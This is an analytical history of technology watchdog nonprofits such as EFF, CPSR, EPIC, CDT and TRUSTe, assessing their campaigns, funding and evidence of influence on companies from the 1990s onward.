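# Technology watchdog organisations since the 1990s: which lasted, which changed companies, and why

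## What these organisations do and how to tell whether they worked

A technology watchdog organisation is a nonprofit that investigates companies' technology and presses them to change it. It belongs to neither a company nor the state, and it cannot order a company to do anything. Several of the best-known American groups date from the 1990s, when households first went online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which litigates over speech and privacy on the internet, opened in 1990. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) split off from older groups a few years later. Newer organisations test face-recognition software for racial bias, bring cases under European data protection law, or try to check the companies that train the most capable AI models.

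A regulator can fine a company. The British data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, an example from *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of who tests AI systems and with what result. A nonprofit with the same findings could only have published them, gone to court, or sent them to the regulator. Regulators can also take press attention that nonprofits need. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, suspected that in countries like Canada the press treats the privacy commissioner as the obvious voice on privacy and sees little need to consult anyone else. Mollard, a former head of a Canadian civil liberties group, thought this too strong in the review *Watching Big Brother Watching*, since a good reporter calls both the commissioner and a nonprofit.

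A trade association speaks for its member companies, though a watchdog's project can become one. EFF helped to launch a privacy seal for websites in 1996 and spun it off two years later, after it had grown into an industry association, as Lucy Bernholz recounts in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. A company that funds a review board usually decides what the board may look at. Birhane and colleagues class an auditor as internal if the company under examination hires it, even when the auditor is a separate firm.

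### Five ways to press a company

Publicity is the cheapest method these organisations use. A company responds because it fears losing customers or staff, or because answering the charge costs more than fixing the fault. The trade magazine CRN, in *Do The Tech Watchdog Groups Need Watching?*, warned technology managers that public charges about customer data are inconvenient and expensive to answer. Sometimes publicity is enough. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how users found a racial pattern in the way Twitter cropped photographs for previews, and how the company discussed it on its blog and committed to changing the cropping. Publicity probably works less well on a firm that sells only to police forces or employers, because its customers are not the people it harms.

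A nonprofit can complain to a regulator, which has legal powers the nonprofit lacks. The regulator may be able to demand documents, impose a fine, or negotiate a consent order, a settlement that binds the company for years and exposes it to penalties if it breaks the terms. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, also lets nonprofits complain and sue on people's behalf. The drawback of a complaint is that the nonprofit loses control, because the regulator decides whether and when to act.

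A nonprofit keeps more of that control in a lawsuit, and a judge can compel a company to hand over internal records and change what it does. The litigation over Google's location tracking is one example, although private law firms ran it rather than a watchdog. The plaintiffs alleged that Google stored people's locations after they had switched off a setting called Location History. Google settled after about 26 months of fighting over documents and testimony. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Settlement Approval* (2024), it agreed to notify users about the settings and, for people turning them on for the first time, to delete location data by default after at most eighteen months. However, Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, argue that strategic litigation was an innovation in the 1970s but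 lost force as its targets built their own organisations to push back.

Watchdogs publish ratings and tests of companies. EFF has rated companies since 2011 on how well they protect users' data from government requests. In an external audit, people outside a company test its system, with or without its consent, and a re-audit repeats the test to see whether the companies named the first time have changed. A published score lets buyers compare firms and gives reporters and regulators something specific to cite. A company that expects a re-audit also has a deadline. However, Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, nonprofits, regulators and consultants, and found that the academic studies seldom produced a clear change in the system tested. Audits that named a target and made a specific demand were more effective. Journalists'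 audits had the most effect, but that ranking is uncertain because the survey defined impact broadly enough to include press coverage alone, and its journalism sample covered only ProPublica and The Markup, which are among the most prominent newsrooms in the field.

Building a tool is the only approach that does not need the company's agreement. EFF's Privacy Badger stops websites from following users around the web. HTTPS Everywhere, which EFF built with the Tor Project, encrypted connections between browsers and websites where possible. Such tools change what companies can collect from each person who installs them. If enough people install one, a company must either offer the same protection itself or find a way round it. The drawback is that somebody has to maintain the software for as long as people rely on it.

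Groups rarely use one of these methods alone. For example, measurements from journalists' investigations contributed to a case in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements.

### Who pays, and what they can ask for

Members give small sums and can leave, as EFF learned in the early 1990s when it lost its supporters' trust by bargaining over a wiretapping law instead of opposing it. Wealthy individuals are easier to keep happy but harder to replace. Bernholz describes years in which one founding donor timed his annual gift to cover EFF's shortfall.

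Foundations usually fund work on a particular subject for a set period, so they influence what a group works on. They also like evidence of progress. Teles and Schmitt complain that funders have trained advocates to present plans with interim goals, although experienced advocates know that such plans are loose guides at best. They advise foundations to judge an organisation's ability to adapt and to stop trying to score each campaign.

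Company money raises the most suspicion, and there is good quantitative evidence about it, though not on exactly the question one would want answered. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched public comments on proposed US federal rules between 2003 and 2016 with gifts from the foundations of large American companies. A nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor if it had received a gift in the preceding year. The comparison holds each pair of company and nonprofit constant, so a standing overlap of interests does not explain the rise. The two comments were also more similar in wording after a gift, and when a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule resembled the donor's comment more closely.

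Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies may be buying comments, or they may be giving money to groups that already agree with them when that agreement is useful. The researchers think the very precise targeting required by the second explanation counts against it, but they cannot rule it out. Even if the second explanation is right, a regulator who does not know about the gift will mistake the nonprofit's comment for independent support. The study covers nonprofits of every kind and does not focus on technology watchdogs. Because it measures what grantees said, it would not show whether a watchdog goes quiet about its own funder, which is the more common worry.

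Some watchdogs also receive money from lawsuits. A cy pres award (from the Norman French for "as near as possible") is class-action settlement money that a court gives to nonprofits because it isn't practical to pay the class members. In the Google location case, Google paid $62 million to settle with a class of about 247.7 million people, roughly three-quarters of the US population. After lawyers' fees and expenses, $42.64 million remained, or about 17 cents per person. The court divided it among 21 nonprofits, including EFF, EPIC and CDT. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the arrangement in August 2026 in *Patacsil v. Google LLC*. The majority reasoned that a claims process could pay only a small fraction of the class, would take as much as $8.2 million to administer, and could not verify who belonged to the class. The dissenting judge thought that ordinary verification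 methods might well be enough, and that nobody had shown that the money could not be distributed.

The dissent also noted, more importantly for watchdogs, that defendants have sometimes had an interest in the charities that receive the money. An earlier Facebook settlement, for example, set up a charity that one of the company's executives helped to run. In the location case, Google and the plaintiffs' lawyers jointly proposed the recipients, all of them independent charities. A group that hopes for such awards therefore has some reason to stay acceptable to the companies it may have to criticise. This incentive is weaker than with a yearly corporate grant, because the company has no grant to renew and the recipients report to the court every six months on how they spend the money.

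CDT and EFF defended the practice in a brief to the Supreme Court (CDT, 2018), arguing that pooling payments too small to distribute does more good for everyone in the class. Both organisations have an obvious stake in the outcome. Privacy groups have also quarrelled in public over who deserves a share, according to an article on the site of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. It is uncertain how long this income will last. The lawyer behind the objection to the Google settlement said he would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to the Daily Journal article *Google privacy settlement objector plans Supreme Court appeal* (2026).

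Governments fund some of this work too. A group that accepts government grants risks losing them if it criticises the state or a new government takes office. The American Civil Liberties Union refuses government funding.

### Four questions, and three grades of evidence

A watchdog organisation can be judged on four things: whether it survived, whether a company changed, whether the organisation caused the change, and whether the change lasted. A group can do well on one of these and badly on the rest, and its survival shows only that someone kept funding it.

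The useful measure of whether these organisations worked is documented change, meaning a specific alteration in a company's product, policy or conduct that a source other than the watchdog confirms. A meeting or a promise to "take privacy seriously" does not count. Bennett told a reporter that big corporations undoubtedly listen to privacy advocates, which may well be true but does not show what the corporations did afterwards.

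Showing that a watchdog caused a change is the hard part. Evaluators distinguish attribution from contribution. *Advocacy evaluation measuring policy influence* (European Evaluation Society, 2022) defines attribution as how much of a change one organisation's effort produced, and contribution as how the organisation helped, without estimating its share. Most watchdogs can at best show contribution. Teles and Schmitt point out that many groups will claim to have been decisive in passing the same law, and that luck may explain more than any of them. They compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, which were both long, well funded and well organised. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor.

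They conclude that judging a single campaign is almost impossible. That seems right for national legislation, with its hundreds of participants. It is too pessimistic for some of what watchdogs do. A demand that one company alter one feature has a date, a named target and sometimes a set of similar companies that nobody pressed, so the evidence can be better or worse:

- **Strong:** a measurement before and after with a comparison group, or a company, court or regulator naming the watchdog's action as the cause.
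- **Moderate:** a specific demand that the company met soon afterwards.
- **Weak:** only the watchdog's own claim.

An invented case shows why a demand met promptly rates no higher than moderate. Suppose a nonprofit reports in March that Brackwell, a maker of doorbell cameras, keeps customers' video for ever, and demands that it delete the video after 30 days. In May Brackwell announces exactly that. The nonprofit puts the victory in its annual report. But Brackwell's storage bill had doubled over the winter, and its managers had settled on 30 days in January. A state law due to take effect in July would have forced the same limit anyway. A competitor that no campaign had ever mentioned cut its own storage period in May as well. Every date in the annual report is correct, and the March report probably changed nothing. A comparison with the competitor would have exposed this, since the company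 under pressure did no better than the company left alone. (It is also possible that the legislators got the idea from the nonprofit's testimony two years earlier, in which case it deserves credit for something it never claimed.)

It is often hard to tell which action led a company to change. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, commissioned an audit of its tools from a consultancy called ORCAA and set the scope itself. EPIC, meanwhile, filed a complaint against HireVue with the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces. Birhane and colleagues stress that it did so only after EPIC's complaint. That makes the complaint a more likely cause than the audit, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

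Teles and Schmitt use the political scientist Eric Patashnik's term "policy durability" for whether a change lasts. Airline deregulation in the United States lasted, whereas the tax reform of 1986 was gradually undone. Company promises can also be undone gradually, and often nobody is checking by then. Google's commitments in the location settlement bind it for at least three years, so a fair test would look at what the company does in the fourth.

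### What the record leaves out

Surviving groups shape the histories of this field. Bernholz's account of EFF openly discusses its debts and quarrels, but mostly quotes people who founded or ran the organisation. Groups that closed have no staff to keep their archives online or return a historian's call. The Australian Privacy Foundation's page *Colin Bennett's 'The Privacy Advocates'* reproduces the passages of Bennett's book about the foundation, including the judgement that it has a big reputation for a small organisation. That judgement may be accurate, but readers who learn about the field from such pages will overestimate the share of groups that succeeded, and will tend to credit the survivors' methods when their survival may have owed more to one patient donor.

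The record understates the effect of prevention, because a harm that never happened leaves almost nothing to measure. The Australian foundation grew out of the campaign that defeated a national identity card, the Australia Card, in the 1980s. The defeat is on record, but nobody can count the intrusions the card would have brought. Prevention is even harder to trace inside companies. When managers drop a feature because they fear bad publicity, there may be no announcement or document, and even the watchdog may never hear of it.

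Bennett's *The Privacy Advocates* (2008) was an early attempt to assess these groups as a whole. Its question about surveillance practices was "who mobilizes against them, how and with what effect?" Bennett interviewed advocates in several countries and sorted their organisations by how central privacy was to their work, from those that worked only on privacy to those that came to it through another cause, such as consumer rights. The book covers the advocates and their methods better than their effect. Parsons (2008), who was Bennett's doctoral student, wished in his review that the book had shown which stages of policymaking the campaigns influenced. He noted that the advocates had had real successes but had arguably done very little to raise privacy standards internationally.

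Bennett considered himself a privacy advocate, according to Mollard, but his later verdict was mixed. In *Asia-Pacific privacy advocates discuss how to gain more influence*, Bennett and Ruiz Diaz describe the network of 2008 as uncoordinated, dominated by American groups and chronically short of money, with some notable successes. They add that the book was still the only full-length study of the network.

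## 1981 to 2001: the first organisations, the encryption dispute and privacy seals

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) closed in 2013 but, unlike most groups that closed, left a large archive that historians have used. It started in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, where some computer scientists feared that a computer fault could set off a nuclear war. They registered CPSR as a nonprofit early in 1983. That March, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. CPSR's members replied that the software would be too large and complex to trust, and that nobody could test it properly before a real attack.

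CPSR questioned whether the computers would work, which its members had the training to judge, while other anti-nuclear groups questioned the morality of the weapons. CPSR's members were also arguing against military money that paid for much of their own field, which harmed their careers somewhat. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) attributes much of the group's credibility to this willingness to argue against their own interest.

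CPSR took up civil liberties almost by accident, because its newsletter editors wanted more variety and were receiving good articles on the subject. In 1988 it published a critical report on the FBI's plans for its national crime database, and the FBI dropped a proposed feature for tracking people's movements, including those of people not charged with a crime. CPSR's president, Eric Roberts, later wrote that the report had received public credit for this. If the credit came from the FBI, the evidence of the report's influence is strong. But in the passage Finn and DuPont quote, Roberts doesn't say who gave the credit, so moderate is the safer grade.

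### Lotus MarketPlace

CPSR's best-known success against a company came soon afterwards. In April 1990 Lotus Development, one of the largest software firms of the time, announced Lotus MarketPlace: Households. For $695 a small business would get a compact disc of marketing data about 120 million people in 80 million American households. According to The Christian Science Monitor (1990), the data on each person included age, marital status, shopping habits and an estimate of income. A shopkeeper could search for single parents living within two miles and print mailing labels for them.

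The data came from Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, which took the names and addresses from people's credit reports. People had given those details to get a loan or a credit card, and most had no idea that anyone would use them for advertising. Letting people opt out was also a practical problem, because nobody could delete a name from a disc that a customer had already bought. A traditional mailing-list firm kept its list on its own mainframe and could delete a name at once.

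Lotus's trouble began in autumn 1990, when a privacy organisation invited a *Wall Street Journal* reporter to its demonstration of the product. *Policy to Avoid a Privacy Disaster* (Culnan, 2019) describes the episode but does not name the organisation. The resulting article reached the RISKS Digest, an online forum about the dangers of computing, and readers copied it to other networks. Somebody circulated the email address of Lotus's chief executive, Jim Manzi. Marc Rotenberg, who ran CPSR's Washington office, said the product "simply shouldn't be allowed on the market."

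About 30,000 people asked for their names to be removed, though some accounts call these requests complaints. That was only one in every 4,000 people in the database, so the number alone probably didn't frighten Lotus. The company had more reason to worry about the customers who threatened to stop buying 1-2-3, the spreadsheet its business depended on. The technology writer Simson Garfinkel reported these threats a few months later in *New Privacy Threats*.

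Lotus and Equifax cancelled the product on 23 January 1991, two months before it was due to ship. In a joint statement, they cited public concern, what they called misunderstanding of the product, and the "substantial, unexpected additional costs" of dealing with privacy properly. Forrette (1991) copied the statement to an online discussion group that week in *Press Release of Lotus Decision on Household Database*. Manzi described an "emotional firestorm" and said the product was not part of Lotus's core business, but he still maintained that the product had protected people's privacy.

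There is strong evidence that public protest caused the cancellation of MarketPlace. The company gave the protest as a reason, and its second reason was the cost of answering the objections. There is moderate evidence that CPSR contributed. CPSR made a specific demand and Lotus met it within months, but neither company named CPSR or any other organisation as the cause. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had also condemned the product, and many of the people who wrote in had simply read about it online. Whichever group arranged the demonstration probably deserves much of the credit, since the demonstration led to the newspaper article. The Los Angeles Times asked Rotenberg to comment on the cancellation for *Lotus and Equifax Dump Consumer Data Project*, which suggests that reporters already saw CPSR as a leading opponent.

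Some of the protest was mistaken. The discs held broad income ranges, based mostly on where people lived, but one person who wrote in believed they would list actual salaries, according to *Secrets for Sale*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason that was sceptical of the campaign. Lotus had also designed the software so that users could not look someone up by name. But even *Secrets for Sale* accepted the central objection, that Equifax had taken information given for one purpose and used it for another without telling anyone.

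The campaign's effect on privacy is less clear. Garfinkel pointed out that large businesses could already buy all this information elsewhere, and MarketPlace would only have made it cheaper and quicker to use. The more important result may have come in August 1991, when Equifax announced that it would leave the marketing-data business except for credit-related purposes, saying that staying would not be socially responsible. That October it urged Congress to make its competitors do the same, although once it had left, it also had a commercial reason to want them out.

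Lotus was an unusually easy target. It hadn't yet sold any copies of the product, so it had no buyers to disappoint, and it had another, far more valuable product to protect.

### How CPSR ran out of members and money

By the time Lotus gave in, CPSR was in serious trouble. Its membership had peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89, with twenty-one local chapters. It fell to 2,100 in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995, while computers were spreading into homes. The issue that had brought most of the founders together was disappearing as the Cold War ended. Foundations had stopped giving, and the group risked being unable to pay its staff. When its executive director, Gary Chapman, left, it couldn't afford to replace him straight away.

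In 1990 the newly founded EFF gave CPSR $275,000, the largest gift CPSR ever received. The donors earmarked it for work on civil liberties online, which until then had interested few of CPSR's members. Finn and DuPont think the money probably saved the organisation, but it also changed what the organisation did. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist and long-standing member, complained in 1991 that lawyers were now producing most of the civil liberties work, and that their arguments were legal and social rather than technical. Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, saw no way to argue that CPSR's expertise qualified it to comment on most of these problems.

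EFF's gift influenced which subjects CPSR worked on, but there is no sign that it softened what CPSR said about a company linked to the donor. Mitch Kapor, one of EFF's founders, had also founded Lotus, though he had left the company in 1986, and CPSR still campaigned against Lotus's MarketPlace.

CPSR had spent EFF's money by about 1994. In the same year Rotenberg left to run a new organisation and took the Washington privacy work with him. CPSR continued with a shrinking membership. It dissolved in May 2013 (Stanford Libraries, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility records, 1980-2004*). In its farewell notice, the group wrote that hundreds of other organisations now worked on the same concerns and that the age of participatory membership organisations was apparently over (Public Sphere Project, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*).

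That explanation is probably incomplete, because EFF also depended on individual supporters and recovered from a crisis of its own. Unlike EFF, CPSR had no single issue after 1989 and had handed its most successful project to somebody else. The spin-off can't have started the decline, though, since CPSR had lost a third of its members before Rotenberg left. Ornstein also thought the chapters were a mistake, because computer scientists were spread too unevenly across the country for small chapters to hold together.

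### Three new organisations

EFF grew out of a series of police raids. On 1 March 1990 the US Secret Service took the computers of Steve Jackson Games, a small games publisher in Texas. It believed that an employee had posted a stolen telephone-company document and that a forthcoming role-playing book encouraged computer crime. Kapor and John Perry Barlow, a Wyoming rancher who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, had got to know each other on an online bulletin board where people were discussing such raids. They announced EFF that July. John Gilmore, who had made his money at Sun Microsystems, was the third founder, and Steve Wozniak of Apple also gave money. EFF paid for the publisher to sue the government, and in 1993 a federal judge ruled that the Secret Service had broken the law.

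Privacy International, which still exists, also dates from 1990. Simon Davies, an Australian campaigner, started it as a network of advocates from several countries, based first in Sydney and later in London. CPSR obtained a $5,000 grant to organise the network's first meeting.

The third was EPIC, which CPSR launched jointly with the Fund for Constitutional Government, another American nonprofit. It opened on 29 April 1994 with Rotenberg as director. *New Electronic Privacy Group Formed* (Banisar, 1994), the announcement posted online, still gave a CPSR email address. One of CPSR's offices therefore outlasted CPSR by continuing as EPIC, without the chapters.

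### EFF and the wiretapping law

EFF nearly destroyed itself within five years of its founding. The FBI had been asking Congress since 1992 for a law that would force telephone companies to build networks that police could tap, arguing that digital equipment was making wiretaps difficult. EFF helped to stop the first versions. In 1994 the FBI's new director, Louis Freeh, made the bill one of his main priorities, and EFF helped to write the version that Congress passed that October, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA).

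Jerry Berman, a former ACLU lobbyist who ran EFF's policy work in Washington, was responsible. Some of EFF's supporters had never wanted an office there. According to Bernholz's history in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, eleven activists asked the board for local chapters and a commitment to lawsuits instead of lawmaking at a two-day retreat in Atlanta before the move, and the board refused.

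In its defence, EFF said that some version of the bill was certain to pass. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, who had helped to block the earlier versions, had reached that conclusion and asked EFF to help them draft a narrower one. In August 1994 EFF called itself "deeply troubled" by the idea of networks built for wiretapping but judged the new text much less intrusive than the FBI's. Its negotiators got the internet and other online services excluded. They also removed language that would have let police start a wiretap remotely, without the telephone company's staff knowing. Andrew Taubman, EFF's executive director, said that nobody working there had wanted to support a wiretap bill, but that being effective meant making such choices.

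The ACLU and EPIC opposed the law, objecting that every amendment had left its main purpose intact, which was to give the police a say in how the telephone system was designed. Earlier drafts had left the telephone companies to recover the cost of the changes from their customers, but the final law set aside about $500 million of public money to reimburse them. *Cyberspace confrontation* (Garfinkel, 1994), in the *Boston Globe*, reported Rotenberg's allegation that EFF dropped its objection once the telephone companies had dropped theirs.

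EFF took the companies' money. It received $1,052,721 in contributions in 1993, including $312,546 from Kapor. Garfinkel (1995), in *A Hackers Group Is Hacked*, listed gifts from seven companies: $75,000 each from AT&T, Microsoft and Sun Microsystems, $50,000 each from Apple and IBM, $47,500 from Lotus and $35,000 from Bell Atlantic. These gifts total $407,500, nearly two-fifths of the year's contributions.

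The gifts don't prove Rotenberg's case, since companies may have paid EFF because Berman already believed in negotiating alongside them. Bertrand and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in their study of corporate gifts. Berman had taken much the same approach to freedom of information at the ACLU, before he had any telephone companies as donors. But a group that gets two-fifths of its income from an industry involved in the negotiations can't easily show that it would have made the same compromise without the money, and EFF lost much of its credibility for that reason.

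Whether the compromise was wise depends largely on whether the bill would have passed anyway. Both houses passed it by voice vote, which suggests that few members cared to fight it. But EFF was the only civil liberties group that visibly supported the law, and its support may have made opposition easier to ignore. EFF member Michael Riddle accepted that the bill may have been bound to pass, but thought a well-run campaign might at least have embarrassed the FBI much more. The protection for the internet also proved less durable than it looked. By 1998 EFF was asking Congress to repeal or suspend the law, complaining that the FBI was demanding powers Congress had denied it. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband providers and some internet telephone services. EFF and others sued, as EFF's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA)* records,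 but a federal appeals court sided with the commission in 2006.

### The split

Berman left EFF at the end of 1994 and took its policy staff with him to found CDT. Accounts of why he left differ. The journalist Brock Meeks (1994), in *Changes in the Wind At EFF*, reported that the board had fired Berman in October for managing staff and money poorly. Berman called this "baloney" and suggested that he might have wanted to leave. According to Meeks, the board thought he had done an excellent job on the wiretap bill but no longer wanted EFF to make deals in Washington. Garfinkel heard that Berman felt let down by directors who had lost their nerve after agreeing to compromise.

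Several of EFF's corporate donors followed Berman to CDT. AT&T, Bell Atlantic, Apple and Microsoft had given EFF a combined $235,000 in 1993, and all four helped fund CDT's launch, as did the telephone company Nynex. CDT was always open about its plan to work with companies. It argued that laws on surveillance and speech get written whether or not civil liberties groups take part, and that companies can be powerful allies against the government. A later profile, eWeek's *Bridge to the Hill*, described CDT as a bridge between corporate America and civil liberties advocates.

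When EFF moved to San Francisco, it had lost half its staff and owed more than $200,000. It had five executive directors between 1994 and 2001. It survived mostly because Gilmore gave it office space and covered its running costs, and partly because its lawyers kept winning cases while the management changed. If Gilmore had withdrawn this support in 1996, EFF would probably be remembered today, if at all, for supporting the wiretap bill.

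CDT had steadier money early on, while EFF had more freedom to sue. Both organisations lasted, so it is hard to say that either approach was wrong for survival.

### The encryption dispute

The groups that had fallen out over wiretapping agreed about encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip would contain a secret key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of the key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to calls. Nobody would have to buy a Clipper telephone, but the government planned to buy them itself and hoped they would become standard.

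CPSR organised a petition against the plan, in what may have been the first use of the internet for a petition. EFF also opposed the plan. Bernholz's history says that EFF did not, but Bernholz seems to have confused Clipper with the wiretapping bill. Many technology companies were hostile to the plan because foreign customers were unlikely to buy equipment if the American government held the keys to it.

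The most damaging setback for Clipper came in 1994, when Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. Blaze was a researcher at Bell Laboratories, part of AT&T, which was making the first Clipper telephones. Each call carried a block of data that police would need to find the right key. The receiving chip checked that the block was genuine, but the check was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. A computer could generate false blocks until one passed. The call would then go through normally, and the block would be useless to the police. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the telephones, and the plan was effectively over by 1996. The petition may have helped to make Clipper unpopular, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of Blaze's discovery and the lack of customers.

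A longer argument concerned exports. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. For most of the 1990s they could freely export only software with short keys, which were easy to break, and many sold this weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two. The rules also covered publication. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1995 he sued with EFF's support. His lead lawyer was Cindy Cohn, who later became EFF's executive director.

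*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* left no appeals court precedent, although it is usually remembered as the case that established computer code as speech. The district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech under the First Amendment, and then that the licensing system was unconstitutional. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. That September the full court decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it could not be cited as precedent. The rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules in January 2000. The case returned to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

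Only the district court's rulings remained, and those do not bind other courts. The case never reached the Supreme Court, although some accounts, including Bernholz's, credit it with the decision. A similar suit by a law professor, Peter Junger, produced a better precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional.

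EFF also attacked the government's position by building a machine to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard since 1977. DES used a 56-bit key, which gives about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and officials had suggested that searching them all was impractical without vast resources. Volunteers had found a key in 1997 using thousands of networked computers, but it took them months. Gilmore led the EFF project, working with a small firm, Cryptography Research. The machine cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try every key in roughly nine days. In July 1998 it solved a public challenge in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the keys. EFF published the design in a printed book, with code that readers could scan, because the export rules covered electronic copies but not paper ones.

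The machine showed, in a way a lawsuit could not, that DES was weak. Anyone who doubted this could read how a nonprofit had broken the cipher for the price of a house. The demonstration affected policy less than EFF's supporters sometimes imply. The government had started looking for a replacement for DES in January 1997, eighteen months before the demonstration. The administration relaxed export controls on 56-bit products two months after it, but by then customers had good reason to want stronger encryption.

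The rules of January 2000 gave both sides of the anti-control coalition most of what they wanted. Companies could export encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post open source code online if they notified the government. The second change directly addressed Bernstein's complaint, and only four months after losing before the panel, the government announced that it would loosen the rules. Together, these facts are moderate evidence that the lawsuit mattered.

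Industry almost certainly mattered more to the first change. Software companies had been telling Congress for years that they were losing sales, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. By then more than half the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. Industry and the watchdogs had worked together on the issue since at least 1991, when CPSR and EFF held a conference on encryption with RSA Data Security, the leading seller of the technology. The companies had lobbyists and lost revenue to point to, and the watchdogs added the constitutional argument and a plaintiff who wasn't selling anything.

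None of this shows that watchdogs could make a company do something it did not want to do. Their opponent in both the Steve Jackson case and the encryption dispute was the government, and companies stood to make money if the watchdogs won on encryption. Of the campaigns in these years, only the one against MarketPlace clearly tested whether watchdogs could make a company act against its own interests.

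### TRUSTe, a seal paid for by the sites it certified

When EFF turned to company privacy in 1996, it chose to work with companies. It helped to launch a privacy seal, first called eTRUST and later TRUSTe. Any website could pay to be certified if its privacy practices met certain standards. Most Americans had never bought anything online, and companies wanted to reassure them without new laws. Before the spin-off of TRUSTe in 1998, EFF's lawyers had become uneasy about fighting for personal privacy while the organisation supported an industry body that existed partly to prevent regulation.

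The sites that TRUSTe certified also paid it, which gave it an obvious reason to be lenient, since every site it rejected was a lost customer. Researchers have since studied the same incentive among paid inspectors in other industries. A second problem, which economists call adverse selection, would have existed even if TRUSTe had checked sites honestly against low standards. A seal helps a dubious site much more than a well-known shop that people already trust, so dubious sites have more reason to apply.

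In 2006 Benjamin Edelman, then a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, tested whether it was happening. He took a list of more than half a million websites that customers of a large internet provider had visited and noted which carried TRUSTe's seal. He measured trustworthiness using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software downloaded programs to check them for spyware, and gave each site a new email address to see whether junk mail followed.

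Edelman reported in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that 5.4 per cent of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. A visitor who saw the seal therefore had reason to trust the site slightly less. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so it probably did not arise just because certified sites were larger and more commercial, with more ways to misbehave. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were a little safer than average. This suggests that lax standards were a large part of TRUSTe's problem, although both organisations charged the sites they certified.

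The study is limited because SiteAdvisor looked for spyware and junk mail, whereas TRUSTe mainly checked whether a site had a proper privacy policy and followed it. A site could legitimately pass one test and fail the other. The comparison also does not show that the seal made any site behave worse. But visitors who saw the seal were unlikely to know how little it covered, and its name encouraged them to assume it covered more.

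TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection regulator, accused it of skipping the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The commission also said TRUSTe had let client sites go on describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and accepted a consent order that forbade it to misrepresent how it certified sites but allowed it to go on charging the companies it certified.

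## 1999 to 2019: complaints and lawsuits in the United States

By the time the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against TRUSTe, EPIC had been sending the commission complaints about much larger companies for more than a decade. In February 1999 the FTC finalised its first order on internet privacy, against GeoCities, which hosted people's home pages and had misled them about what it did with their personal details. Watchdogs could see from the order that the commission would treat a false privacy statement much like any other false advertisement.

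### From broken promise to consent order

The United States had no general privacy law covering companies, so a website could legally collect almost anything about adults. But the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a company that publishes a privacy policy and then ignores it is deceiving its customers. A watchdog therefore began by comparing the company's promises with what the product did.

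The group then described the difference in a complaint and said what remedy it wanted. If the FTC chose to investigate, the commissioners could bring charges once they had "reason to believe" that the company was breaking the law. The company usually settled without admitting anything. The public then had 30 days to comment before the commissioners decided whether to make the order final, as the FTC explained when it announced its settlement with Google.

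These orders usually lasted 20 years. A company normally paid no fine for a first deception, because the act doesn't provide for one. It risked a fine only if it later broke the order. The maximum per violation was $11,000 in 2002 and $16,000 in 2011. With millions of users, the fines could add up to a huge sum, but only if the FTC chose to pursue them.

The method works best against companies that promise a lot, so a company can lower its risk by promising less while still collecting as much data.

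### Microsoft Passport and ChoicePoint

Microsoft's Passport let people sign in to many websites with one name and password, and could store their credit card numbers. Microsoft advertised a "high level of Web Security". In July 2001 EPIC and twelve other groups, including EFF and CPSR, complained to the FTC.

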